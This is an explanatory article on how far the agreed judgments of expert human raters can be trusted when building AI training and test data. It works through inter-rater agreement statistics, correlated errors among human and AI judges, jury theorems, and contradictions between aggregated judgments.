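# When overseers should reject the agreed judgments of expert human raters

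## Expert raters and what their agreement measures

An expert rater is a person with professional training in a field, such as a physician, a lawyer or a chemist, whom an AI developer asks to label, compare or grade a model's outputs in that field. Developers use these judgments to train and test models. Experts are expensive and few people can check their work, so developers usually treat a label on which the raters agree as correct. Such a label is a *consensus*, meaning a judgment that all or nearly all raters of an item share and that no one has yet checked.

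The *overseer* is the person or team that decides which labels go into training or testing. Overseers usually know less about the field than the raters do, so it is normally sensible for them to defer to a consensus. But an overseer may have grounds to reject a consensus if the agreed judgments contradict one another, if they do not follow from the reasons the experts gave, or if a shared bias explains the agreement better than shared knowledge does. Judging any of these cases requires knowing what the agreement is evidence of, which is often less than the agreement percentages suggest.

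### Where expert judgments enter an AI system

In the simplest form of expert judgment, the *preference pair*, a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In rubric grading, the rater marks whether a single response meets a written criterion, such as telling the user to call an ambulance. Experts also write full answers that developers train a model to imitate, and they write or approve *answer keys*, the answers that a benchmark (a standard test for models) counts as correct.

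In many fields, answer keys consist of human judgments, just as preferences do, even though they look more objective. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the keys for subjective problems, including much of medicine, as majority labels, whether or not anyone took a vote. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, the paper counts the final answer as one more opinion, because a different adjudicator might have decided differently. Audits have since overturned some answers in keys that experts approved.

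Preference pairs train the model indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare responses, and a second model, called the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices. The developer then tunes the main model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, using those scores in place of the experts' judgments.

The usual way to fit a reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each item in a comparison has a hidden strength, and each observed preference is a noisy sign of which strength is greater. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the responses that the rater preferred and passed over. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is

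$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs, which makes it, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "logistic regression on reward differences". If the preferred response already scores two points higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12, the loss is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards the rater's order.

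This calculation uses only the order of the two responses, not the rater's reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may favour a confident answer that is wrong. Training then raises the score of that answer exactly as it would raise the score of a correct one. A unanimous mistake also distorts the scores more than a mistake made by a split majority. If seven of ten experts prefer the first response, the loss on that pair is lowest when the first response leads by $\ln(7/3)$, or about 0.85 points. If all ten prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the other pairs and the limits of the training run restrict the gap.

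To *reject* a consensus is to refuse to use it as it stands. The overseer can discard the item, relabel it or send it for further review, and need not substitute a personal opinion for the experts'. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) proposes excluding or downweighting responses from raters who had no real preference to report, but repairing the question or screening the raters where the question itself distorted the answers. If five lawyers all misread an ambiguous criterion in the same way, an overseer who rewrites the criterion and asks them again rejects their first consensus without claiming to know more law than they do.

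### Observed agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two experts each rate the same 1,000 model answers as safe or unsafe. Each marks 50 answers unsafe, and 20 answers appear on both lists.

| | Expert B: unsafe | Expert B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A: unsafe** | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| **Expert A: safe** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Observed agreement* is the share of items to which both experts gave the same label. Here it is 20 plus 920 out of 1,000, or 94%. Most of this agreement arises because both experts nearly always choose "safe". Two people who each labeled 50 answers "unsafe" at random and the rest "safe", without reading any, would both choose "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the answers and both choose "safe" on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. They would agree on 90.5% by chance.

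*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement that was available beyond chance and gives the share of it that the raters achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.94 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.37,$$

where $A_o$ is observed agreement and $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that when one category is rare, kappa comes close to a much more intuitive number: the proportion of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In the example that is 20 out of 50. When one expert flags an answer as unsafe, the other flags it only four times in ten, which is what an overseer building a safety filter needs to know and what the figure of 94% hides.

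*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, 6% in the example, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected between pairs of labels drawn at random from the pool of all 2,000, about 9.5%. Alpha also comes to about 0.37, and the two coefficients differ only in the fourth decimal place. Alpha is more practical for real panels, where few experts rate every item. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) explains that alpha works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with graded scales on which some disagreements are worse than others.

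Gaps this wide between raw agreement and the corrected figure occur in real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), human coders labelled samples of texts for a series of replicated studies. In four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, the coders agreed more than 85% of the time, but alpha was below 0.45. These coders were not trained experts, but the arithmetic is the same when experts label rare categories.

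Researchers often describe such numbers in words, using a scale from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). A kappa up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". The agreement between the two experts above would be "fair". Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists chose the same grade for 43% of the patients in one city and 48% in the other. Content analysts tend to follow stricter conventions, with 0.8 for good reliability and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, but Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

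*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) advises against using the Landis and Koch labels at all. How much agreement is enough depends on the use, the labels ignore sampling uncertainty, and people apply them to coefficients they weren't designed for. For example, Gwet's AC1, a popular alternative to kappa that defines chance agreement differently, is 0.93 for the table above, which moves the same expert ratings from "fair" to "almost perfect".

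Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five experienced obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. Four of them call between 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. Kappa is 0.45 for the whole panel and 0.75 without the fifth obstetrician, which raises the agreement from "moderate" to "substantial". The example doesn't specify which traces were in fact abnormal. The fifth obstetrician could be overcautious or could be the only one reading the traces properly, and removing them would raise kappa by the same amount either way. An overseer who removes raters until kappa clears some threshold is therefore removing dissenters without knowing whether the labels are getting better.

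### Reliability and validity

If the two experts now mark exactly the same 50 of the 1,000 answers as unsafe, observed agreement is 1 and kappa is (1 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 1. Kappa would still be 1 if both experts were wrong about every answer, with the 50 they flagged being safe and the other 950 unsafe, because the formula has no term for the correct answer.

Two experts are unlikely to get every label backwards, but they could plausibly share a smaller set of errors. Two toxicologists who learned the same outdated rule might review 1,000 answers, label the same 50 harmless ones "unsafe", and pass the rest, including 50 dangerous ones. Their kappa would be 1 and their accuracy 90%, but every "unsafe" label would be wrong.

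Agreement scores can also be low when most labels are correct. Artstein and Poesio consider two coders who assign labels at random, but in the right proportions, to items of which 95% belong in one category. Both coders label at least 85.7% of the items correctly, yet kappa is zero. The low score is fair because the coders cannot tell the categories apart, but it does not measure how many labels are right.

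Kappa and alpha measure *reliability*, the extent to which repeated or parallel ratings of the same items give the same result. *Validity* is the extent to which ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Reliability matters for validity because raters who contradict each other cannot all be right. But Artstein and Poesio write that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", since two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong.

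Ghafouri and colleagues give an example closer to AI training. One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each may be perfectly consistent from one session to the next, so repeating the test won't reveal that they are measuring different things. If every member of a panel took "helpful" to mean informative, the panel would be consistent too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from preference data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These annotators were not a professional panel, but the result shows that labels can depend heavily on which annotators the overseer keeps. It can't show that the new verdicts were more accurate than the old ones.

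An overseer can use agreement statistics to detect raters' random errors, but not their shared ones. Random errors, such as a misread sentence or a slip of attention, differ from rater to rater. They cause disagreement, which lowers kappa, and adding raters averages them out. A *shared error* is a wrong judgment on which the raters agree. It raises kappa, and adding raters with the same training may only repeat it. A panel that makes many shared errors will therefore look unusually reliable.

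How raters came to agree therefore matters as much as how often they agree. Artstein and Poesio describe an investor who consults two analysts, one inclined to recommend buying and the other selling. The two will agree less often than a like-minded pair, but when they do, the investor has better reason to trust their advice. Krippendorff's rules for reliability studies require raters to follow written instructions and work independently, and Artstein and Poesio point out that researchers often break these rules when they use experts. Long-term collaborators may agree because they know what the research is for. If raters discuss an item and then vote, their consensus can't be used to measure whether other experts would have reached it.

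### What physicians' agreement looks like in HealthBench

HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, includes one of the largest public collections of expert judgments on AI outputs. Physicians read a conversation and a model's response and marked whether the response met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, which 186 physicians made on 29,511 response-criterion pairs. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

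They also marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so much of their agreement would have arisen by chance. Applying the formula above to the pooled figures gives chance agreement of about 65% and a kappa of roughly 0.37. This kappa is only an approximation because it combines 34 different criteria, but it happens to match that of the two imaginary experts, whose raw agreement was 94%.

The number of physicians per case matters more. 94.1% of cases had exactly two, so an agreed label usually means that two people gave the same answer. Suppose that 60% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met and 40% would not. Two physicians picked at random would agree 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), making the case look settled even though the profession is divided. In 31% of those agreements, both would hold the minority view.

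A larger panel reveals such cases. Elangovan and colleagues took 500 chest X-rays, each labelled independently by five radiologists, and compared the majority label with the readings of three other radiologists. These three matched the majority 95% of the time when the first five were unanimous and 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. With two labels per item, an overseer often cannot tell whether a larger panel would be unanimous or split. Even the 95% figure predicts how another radiologist will label the X-ray, not whether the patient has the disease.

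Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the physicians' differences, first by splitting the variance in the met/not-met marks. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4%, the criterion for 15.8%, and the particular case or chance for the remaining 81.8%. So a few unusually harsh or lenient doctors don't explain the disagreement, and leaving out the votes of the seven most erratic physicians changed the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained at most 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Medical specialty explained little, and a model that used the full text of each case predicted disagreement no better than chance.

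The clearest pattern concerned missing information. A separate group process among physicians had tagged some prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which gave Borgohain and Mariathas 8,526 cases to compare:

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself is unsettled | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

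Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. An overseer should therefore be able to remove some of the disagreement with better prompts, but the tags explain only about 3% of the variance, and most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Some of it may arise because a physician would grade the same case differently a second time. No physician graded a case twice, so the data can't show whether this is true, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

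The middle row shows that physicians agreed just as often when medicine had no settled answer as when the prompt contained no uncertainty. This may partly be because a criterion can measure whether a response hedges properly, and two physicians can agree about that while disagreeing about the treatment. An overseer who sees high agreement on a medical item therefore cannot conclude that the item has a known answer.

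This kind of analysis also could not find an error shared by all 186 physicians, because it only breaks down the differences between their judgments. A shared error would shift the overall pass rate, or the pass rate for a single criterion if it concerned only that one. It would not add to the 22.5% disagreement rate, because the affected cases would be among the 77.5% on which the physicians agreed.

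## How much agreement proves when raters may share an error

An overseer naturally grows more confident with each expert who accepts the same answer. The usual justification is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, but real panels rarely meet its conditions. When they don't, the tenth expert may add almost no evidence beyond the first three, and unanimity among ten can even be weaker evidence than unanimity among four.

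### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem covers a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two premises, competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that it is above one half. Independence means that learning that one voter is right gives no information about whether another is. If both hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

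The majority's accuracy rises quickly with the size of the panel. If each expert is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three experts, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that if 100,000 voters are each right just 51% of the time, their majority is right with a probability of about 0.99999999987. They treat this as a reason to distrust the premises behind the calculation, since real electorates are plainly fallible.

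If the theorem's competence assumption fails and each expert is right less than half the time, a larger panel is less likely to reach a correct majority. When each expert is right only 40% of the time, the majority is correct 35.2% of the time in a panel of three and 26.7% in a panel of nine. Few professionals are wrong that often across their whole field, but they can be on one class of items, as the two toxicologists with the outdated rule were on the answers they flagged.

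Independence fails much more often, and separating the raters doesn't restore it. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to one another. The advisers still read the same bank balance sheets and rely on the same theories about credit markets. If the balance sheets make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the advisers will make the same mistake. Expert raters' judgments also have common causes, including shared textbooks, clinical guidelines and labelling instructions. A *shared bias* is a common cause that pushes several raters towards the same judgment whether or not it is right.

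Suppose that one item in ten is misleading. Each expert is right 85% of the time on ordinary items but only 15% of the time on misleading ones, so each is right 78% of the time overall. A majority of three is right 85.1% of the time and a majority of nine 89.5%. No panel can pass 90%, because a large panel gets nearly every misleading item wrong. An overseer who knew only the 78% figure and assumed independence would expect a majority of nine to be right 97.1% of the time.

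Condorcet's theorem fails on the misleading items even when each kind of item is treated separately. Once the kind of item is fixed, the experts in this example do err independently, but on the misleading items they are no longer competent, so adding experts makes a wrong majority more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Accounting for every common cause makes independence plausible, but it also singles out the circumstances in which most people go wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace both premises with weaker ones and reach the more believable conclusion that large groups are fallible but do better than small ones.

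### The effective number of raters

The *effective number of raters* is the number of independent raters who would supply as much evidence as the actual, correlated panel. To calculate it, score each rater 1 for an error and 0 for a correct judgment on every item, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two raters' scores. If each rater's score has variance $v$, the average score of $k$ raters has variance $v(1+(k-1)r)/k$. The average of $m$ independent raters would have variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives

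$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The effective number of raters falls from the panel's full size at $r=0$ to one at $r=1$. For any $r$ above 0 it cannot exceed $1/r$, so a correlation of 0.25 limits any panel to four effective raters. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in the 1960s. Clemen and Winkler (1985) made the same point about numerical estimates in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, where a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

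Most recent measurements concern AI judges, which are language models that do a rater's job. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it departed from the majority of 100 human annotators, who were not trained experts. The average correlation of errors was 0.391, so

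$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

An overseer who keeps only unanimous labels would keep the 319 items on which all nine models gave the same answer. The models were right on 290 of these and wrong on 29, an error rate of 9.1%. If their errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02%. On the other 22 of the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, they chose different wrong labels, so a filter for unanimity would have caught them. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456. Mixing models from different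 developers barely helped either. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found somewhat more independence. Their ten judges were five small open-weight models, each prompted in two ways, which chose the better of two responses. On 1,133 pairs, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Highly accurate judges are therefore not necessarily independent, and the few errors they still make may be the ones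 they share.

Larger panels of AI judges face the same limit. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put 32 models on the same kind of sentence task and got only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The panel was worth more, 2.3 to 3.8 independent human labels, when the goal was to reproduce the spread of human opinion rather than a single correct label. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations, used to label products in online shops, outperformed every one of its members, although their correlation of 0.36 made the panel worth only about 2.6 votes.

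A more serious limitation of the formula is that correlated errors can come from differences in item difficulty as well as from a shared bias. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the pool for each sentence pair, and got effective numbers of only 4.0 to 5.8. The raters in those draws couldn't have influenced each other. Their labels were correlated because some sentence pairs were clearer than others.

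Difficult items and misleading items can produce the same correlation between experts' errors but have opposite implications for a consensus. In each of two invented panels, nine experts judge answers as right or wrong. For panel A, half the items are so easy that nobody errs, and each expert is right 60% of the time on the rest. For panel B, one item in 17 misleads every expert, and each expert is right 85% of the time on the rest.

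| | Panel A: easy and hard items | Panel B: a few misleading items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each expert | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Effective number of raters | 3 | 3 |
| Majority is right | 86.7% | 93.6% |
| Unanimous judgments that are wrong | 0.03% | 21% |

Panel B's majority is right more often than Panel A's, but its unanimous judgments are wrong about one time in five, compared with about one in 3,900 for Panel A. Both panels have the same effective number because it measures how noisy the average judgment is, not how far to trust a unanimous one.

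Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority, and they constructed a case in which it rose as accuracy fell. They reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges sensitive to the order of the responses already favoured the losing response. With 20% of the labels reversed, most of the affected majorities were wrong, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The panel looked more independent because the errors occurred within one subgroup of judges.

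### Correlated errors among human experts

All of those judges were models, and models that learned from much the same text might share more errors than people do. Comparable figures for professionals who rate AI outputs are hard to get, because computing $r$ requires knowing the right answers.

The closest measurements come from risk analysis, where experts estimate physical or economic quantities, including test quantities whose true values the researchers know. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert aggregation with dependence*, examined 28 expert panels from studies at Delft University of Technology. They recorded whether each expert's central estimate was above or below the true value and calculated the correlations between experts. For eight specialists in how pollutants disperse through the air, the average correlation was about 0.55. By the formula above, the eight were worth about 1.6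 independent experts. All eight erred in the same direction on 10 of the 23 test quantities. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one, given how often each expert guessed high or low.

That panel was an extreme case. Kallen and Cooke could reject independence for only about half the panels, which they describe as weaker dependence than many would have expected. But most of the panels where they could not reject it had few test quantities, which makes dependence hard to detect. They rejected independence for nine of the ten panels that had more than 20 test quantities and a reported result. The exception was a panel of five investment managers forecasting office rents, whose average correlation on an earlier set of 16 quantities was still 0.32. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*,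 examined all the studies in the Delft database and found that where experts' judgments were correlated, models that included the correlation made better forecasts.

| Panel | Raters | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, Kohli | 9 AI judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Preference pairs, Hossain and colleagues | 10 AI judges | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Preference pairs, Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading AI judges | 0.56 | 1.4 |
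| Pollutant dispersion, Kallen and Cooke | 8 human experts | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| Office rents, Kallen and Cooke | 5 human experts | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The human figures are only loosely comparable to the AI figures. Two experts who both guess slightly low have correlated errors even if both estimates are good enough to use, whereas two raters who both pass a dangerous answer have made a real mistake. Still, the Delft panels show that the errors of trained people answering questions in their own field can be as correlated as those of language models.

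Raters in some other professions seem less prone to shared errors. Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, found that combining independent diagnoses by general practitioners made them more accurate, which couldn't happen if the doctors always erred together. In *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, 173 examiners made 8,640 difficult comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. About 80% of the examiners made no false identifications or false exclusions, and a few made most of the errors. This pattern suggests that the errors came more from weaker examiners than from comparisons that would mislead the whole profession, though the few who erred could still have done so on the same comparisons. An overseer therefore can't apply an error correlation from one field to another.

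### When unanimity lowers confidence

In the examples so far, agreement adds less support for the shared judgment than it seems to. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that agreement can also reduce that support. The argument uses Bayes' rule, which revises the probability of a hypothesis according to how well it and its rivals predict the evidence. If there is a small chance that the whole procedure is broken, and a broken procedure produces unanimity more often than a working one, then a long unanimous run is evidence that the procedure is broken.

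Their main example is a police line-up. Based on an experiment with mock witnesses, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that in these each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% after thirteen. Thirteen honest witnesses to a fair line-up would almost never all pick the culprit, so the more likely explanation is a biased line-up, in which their agreement is not evidence of guilt.

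Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea. In most capital cases 23 judges sat, and conviction needed at least 13 votes, but if all 23 voted to convict, the court acquitted the defendant. In their model, 23 votes out of 23 are a sign of a biased trial, which gives the rule a statistical rationale. The Talmud instead bases the rule on the court's duty to postpone a sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues concede that the judges conferred, so their votes weren't independent, and that the figures in the model are guesses. The rule is better evidence that people long ago distrusted unanimity than that they had calculated when to distrust it.

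The same reasoning applies to expert raters. Suppose each expert accepts a right answer with probability 0.8 and a wrong one with probability 0.2, and that half of all answers are right. Suppose also that 2% of items are misleading, so that each expert accepts the answer with probability 0.95 whether it is right or wrong. If all $n$ experts accept an answer, the probability that it is right is

$$P = \frac{0.98\times0.8^n+0.02\times0.95^n}{0.98\times(0.8^n+0.2^n)+0.04\times0.95^n}.$$

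The second column of figures below gives the results, and the others change one assumption at a time.

| Experts, all accepting | No misleading items | 2% misleading, accepted at 0.95 | 2% misleading, accepted at 0.8 | 2% misleading at 0.95, and 30% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | 95.4% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 95.5% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90.7% | 98.0% | 95.7% |
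| 20 | over 99.9% | 72.0% | 98.0% | 94.5% |

The probability that a unanimously accepted answer is right peaks at four experts and then falls, because misleading items make up a growing share of the items accepted unanimously. Ten experts all accept a right answer to an ordinary item only 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), but they all accept the answer to a misleading item 60% of the time. Misleading items make up 2% of the whole set, 6% of the items that three experts accept unanimously, and 56% of those that 20 experts do. With still more experts, the probability would approach 50%, the share of misleading items whose answers are right.

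Confidence falls only if experts accept misleading items more often than ordinary right answers. In the third column of figures, they accept both at the same rate, 0.8. Unanimity is then equally likely for both, and confidence rises to 98.0% and stays there. If experts accepted misleading items at a rate below 0.8, confidence would climb slowly towards 100%.

Including easy items also removes most of the fall in confidence. In the last column, 30% of items are so clear that experts accept right answers with probability 0.95 and wrong ones with probability 0.05. A long unanimous run may then mean that the item is easy rather than that the raters share an error, so confidence falls only from 96.9% to a floor of about 94%. Most rating work is probably closer to this case, since many answers are plainly acceptable and raters agree on them. Confidence falls to 72% only if each expert independently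 rejects a fifth of all right answers and no item is obvious to everyone.

Gunn and colleagues describe two further variations. In the first, misleading items are more often wrong than right, and confidence falls further. If all of the 2% are wrong answers that experts are strongly drawn to accept, the probability after 20 acceptances is only 44%. In the second, experts retain at least a slight ability to tell right from wrong on misleading items, and confidence falls for a while but recovers once the panel is large enough to make use of that ability.

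In the original model, an accepted answer is more likely to be right if a few experts dissent. An answer that all ten experts accept is right with probability 90.7%, compared with 97.7% if nine accept it, 99.5% if eight do, and 94.1% if only six do. Adding the easy items raises the figure for unanimity to 95.7%, which is above the figure for a six-to-four vote but still below that for nine to one. These results don't justify a rule that unanimous labels are bad, because the ranking changes with assumptions that an overseer usually can't check from the votes.

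Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that adding judges doesn't necessarily remove the risk from shared errors. In their constructed case, each judge is better than chance, but the judges tend to vote together when one label is true and split when the other is. Sometimes they all vote for the wrong label. A method that assumes independence then treats their agreement as decisive evidence for that label, and it keeps making such errors however large the panel grows. A method that accounts for how the judges depend on one another can infer the right label from the same votes. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of items with trusted answers to learn this dependence. *JABER* (2026) instead allows for a possible shared bias when checking each label.

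For the small panels that developers use, the limit on confidence matters more than the eventual fall. In the original model, two acceptances give a 91.9% probability that the answer is right, a third raises this to 95.4%, and a fourth adds only half a point. The fourth vote raises the probability much more if it comes from a rater who doesn't share the bias. Suppose this rater is no better than the others on ordinary items, but still accepts right answers with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.2 on the items that mislead everyone else. If that rater agrees with the first three, the probability that the answer is right rises to 98.8%. No number of additional experts with the original bias could raise it that high.

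## Agreed judgments that contradict each other

An overseer needs items with trusted answers to measure how far experts' errors are correlated, and often has none. Contradictions are easier to find. If a panel puts response A above B, B above C and C above A, the overseer can tell that at least one of these judgments is wrong without knowing which response is best. A set of judgments is *coherent* if they can all be true together, but coherent judgments can still all be wrong.

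### Six checks and the data they need

| Check | Example of a failure | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item later | A lawyer passes a contract summary in March and fails the same summary in April | One rater's labels for identical items, from separate sessions |
| Reword it | A request scores 90 for harm in one wording and 20 in another | Items with the same meaning and different wording |
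| Reverse the order | A rater prefers whichever response appears first | The same pair shown both ways round |
| Look for cycles | A over B, B over C, C over A | All three comparisons among at least three responses to one prompt |
| Compare choices with scores | A rater chooses A but gives B the higher score | Choices and scores from the same rater for the same responses |
| Check that probabilities add up | A claim is 70% likely to be true and 50% likely to be false | Probabilities for a claim and its opposite, or for a claim and its parts |

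The last check takes only one session. If an expert gives a 60% chance that an answer is accurate and an 80% chance that it is complete, then to be consistent they must put the chance that it is both between 40% and 60%.

The other checks can't be run on most preference datasets, because these have one comparison per prompt and nobody rates anything twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend having each rater repeat 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, which is enough to expose someone who answers at random but not to rank careful experts. If a rater gives the same label again on 80% of 20 repeated items, the standard error of that figure is 9 percentage points.

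### Coherent experts, incoherent majority

A panel's agreed judgments can contradict each other even if each member's judgments are consistent. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if it is both accurate and complete, and three experts judge it as follows.

| | Accurate? | Complete? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert 1** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Expert 2** | yes | no | no |
| **Expert 3** | no | yes | no |
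| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each expert applies the rule correctly. The majority finds the answer accurate and complete, yet rejects it.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Their first example is a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges split as the experts do above. The defendant goes free if they vote directly on liability. If they vote on the two issues and apply the rule to the results, the defendant is liable. In a second example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two of the three agree that the danger is serious, two that the device works and two that the loss is bearable. But each employee doubts a different one of these points, so all three vote against. A unanimous verdict can therefore conflict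 with the majority's findings even if everyone has reasoned correctly.

The same conflict can occur whenever a panel gives both rubric marks and an overall verdict, and the choice between them affects which errors the panel makes. Suppose three experts each judge accuracy and completeness correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. If they vote on each criterion separately, they accept 80% of answers that are both accurate and complete, compared with only 70% if they vote on the overall verdict. But they also accept 9% of answers that are accurate but incomplete, compared with 7% if they vote on the verdict.

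List and Pettit prove that no voting rule that meets three reasonable conditions can avoid the problem entirely. The rule must work for any combination of coherent individual judgments, treat all voters alike, and treat all propositions alike, so that two propositions with the same votes get the same result. Any such rule will sometimes produce collective judgments that are incomplete (the group accepts neither a proposition nor its negation), inconsistent, or missing something that follows from them.

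The example of the three experts shows why. Two of them accept "accurate", two accept "complete", and two accept "not both accurate and complete". A rule that treats all voters and propositions alike must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them, because the group would then be saying that the answer is inaccurate, incomplete, and both accurate and complete. A similar example exists for every larger panel with an odd number of members, and ties cause the failure in panels with an even number.

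Every way to avoid the contradiction gives up one of the requirements. An overseer can derive the verdict from the criteria or appoint one adjudicator. The experts can discuss the item until their views align, but their judgments are then no longer independent. The overseer can also require more than a bare majority and leave some questions unanswered.

Rankings produce the same problem. If three experts rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent these majority preferences, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these experts' votes gives all three responses the same score, as it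 would if the experts had no preferences.

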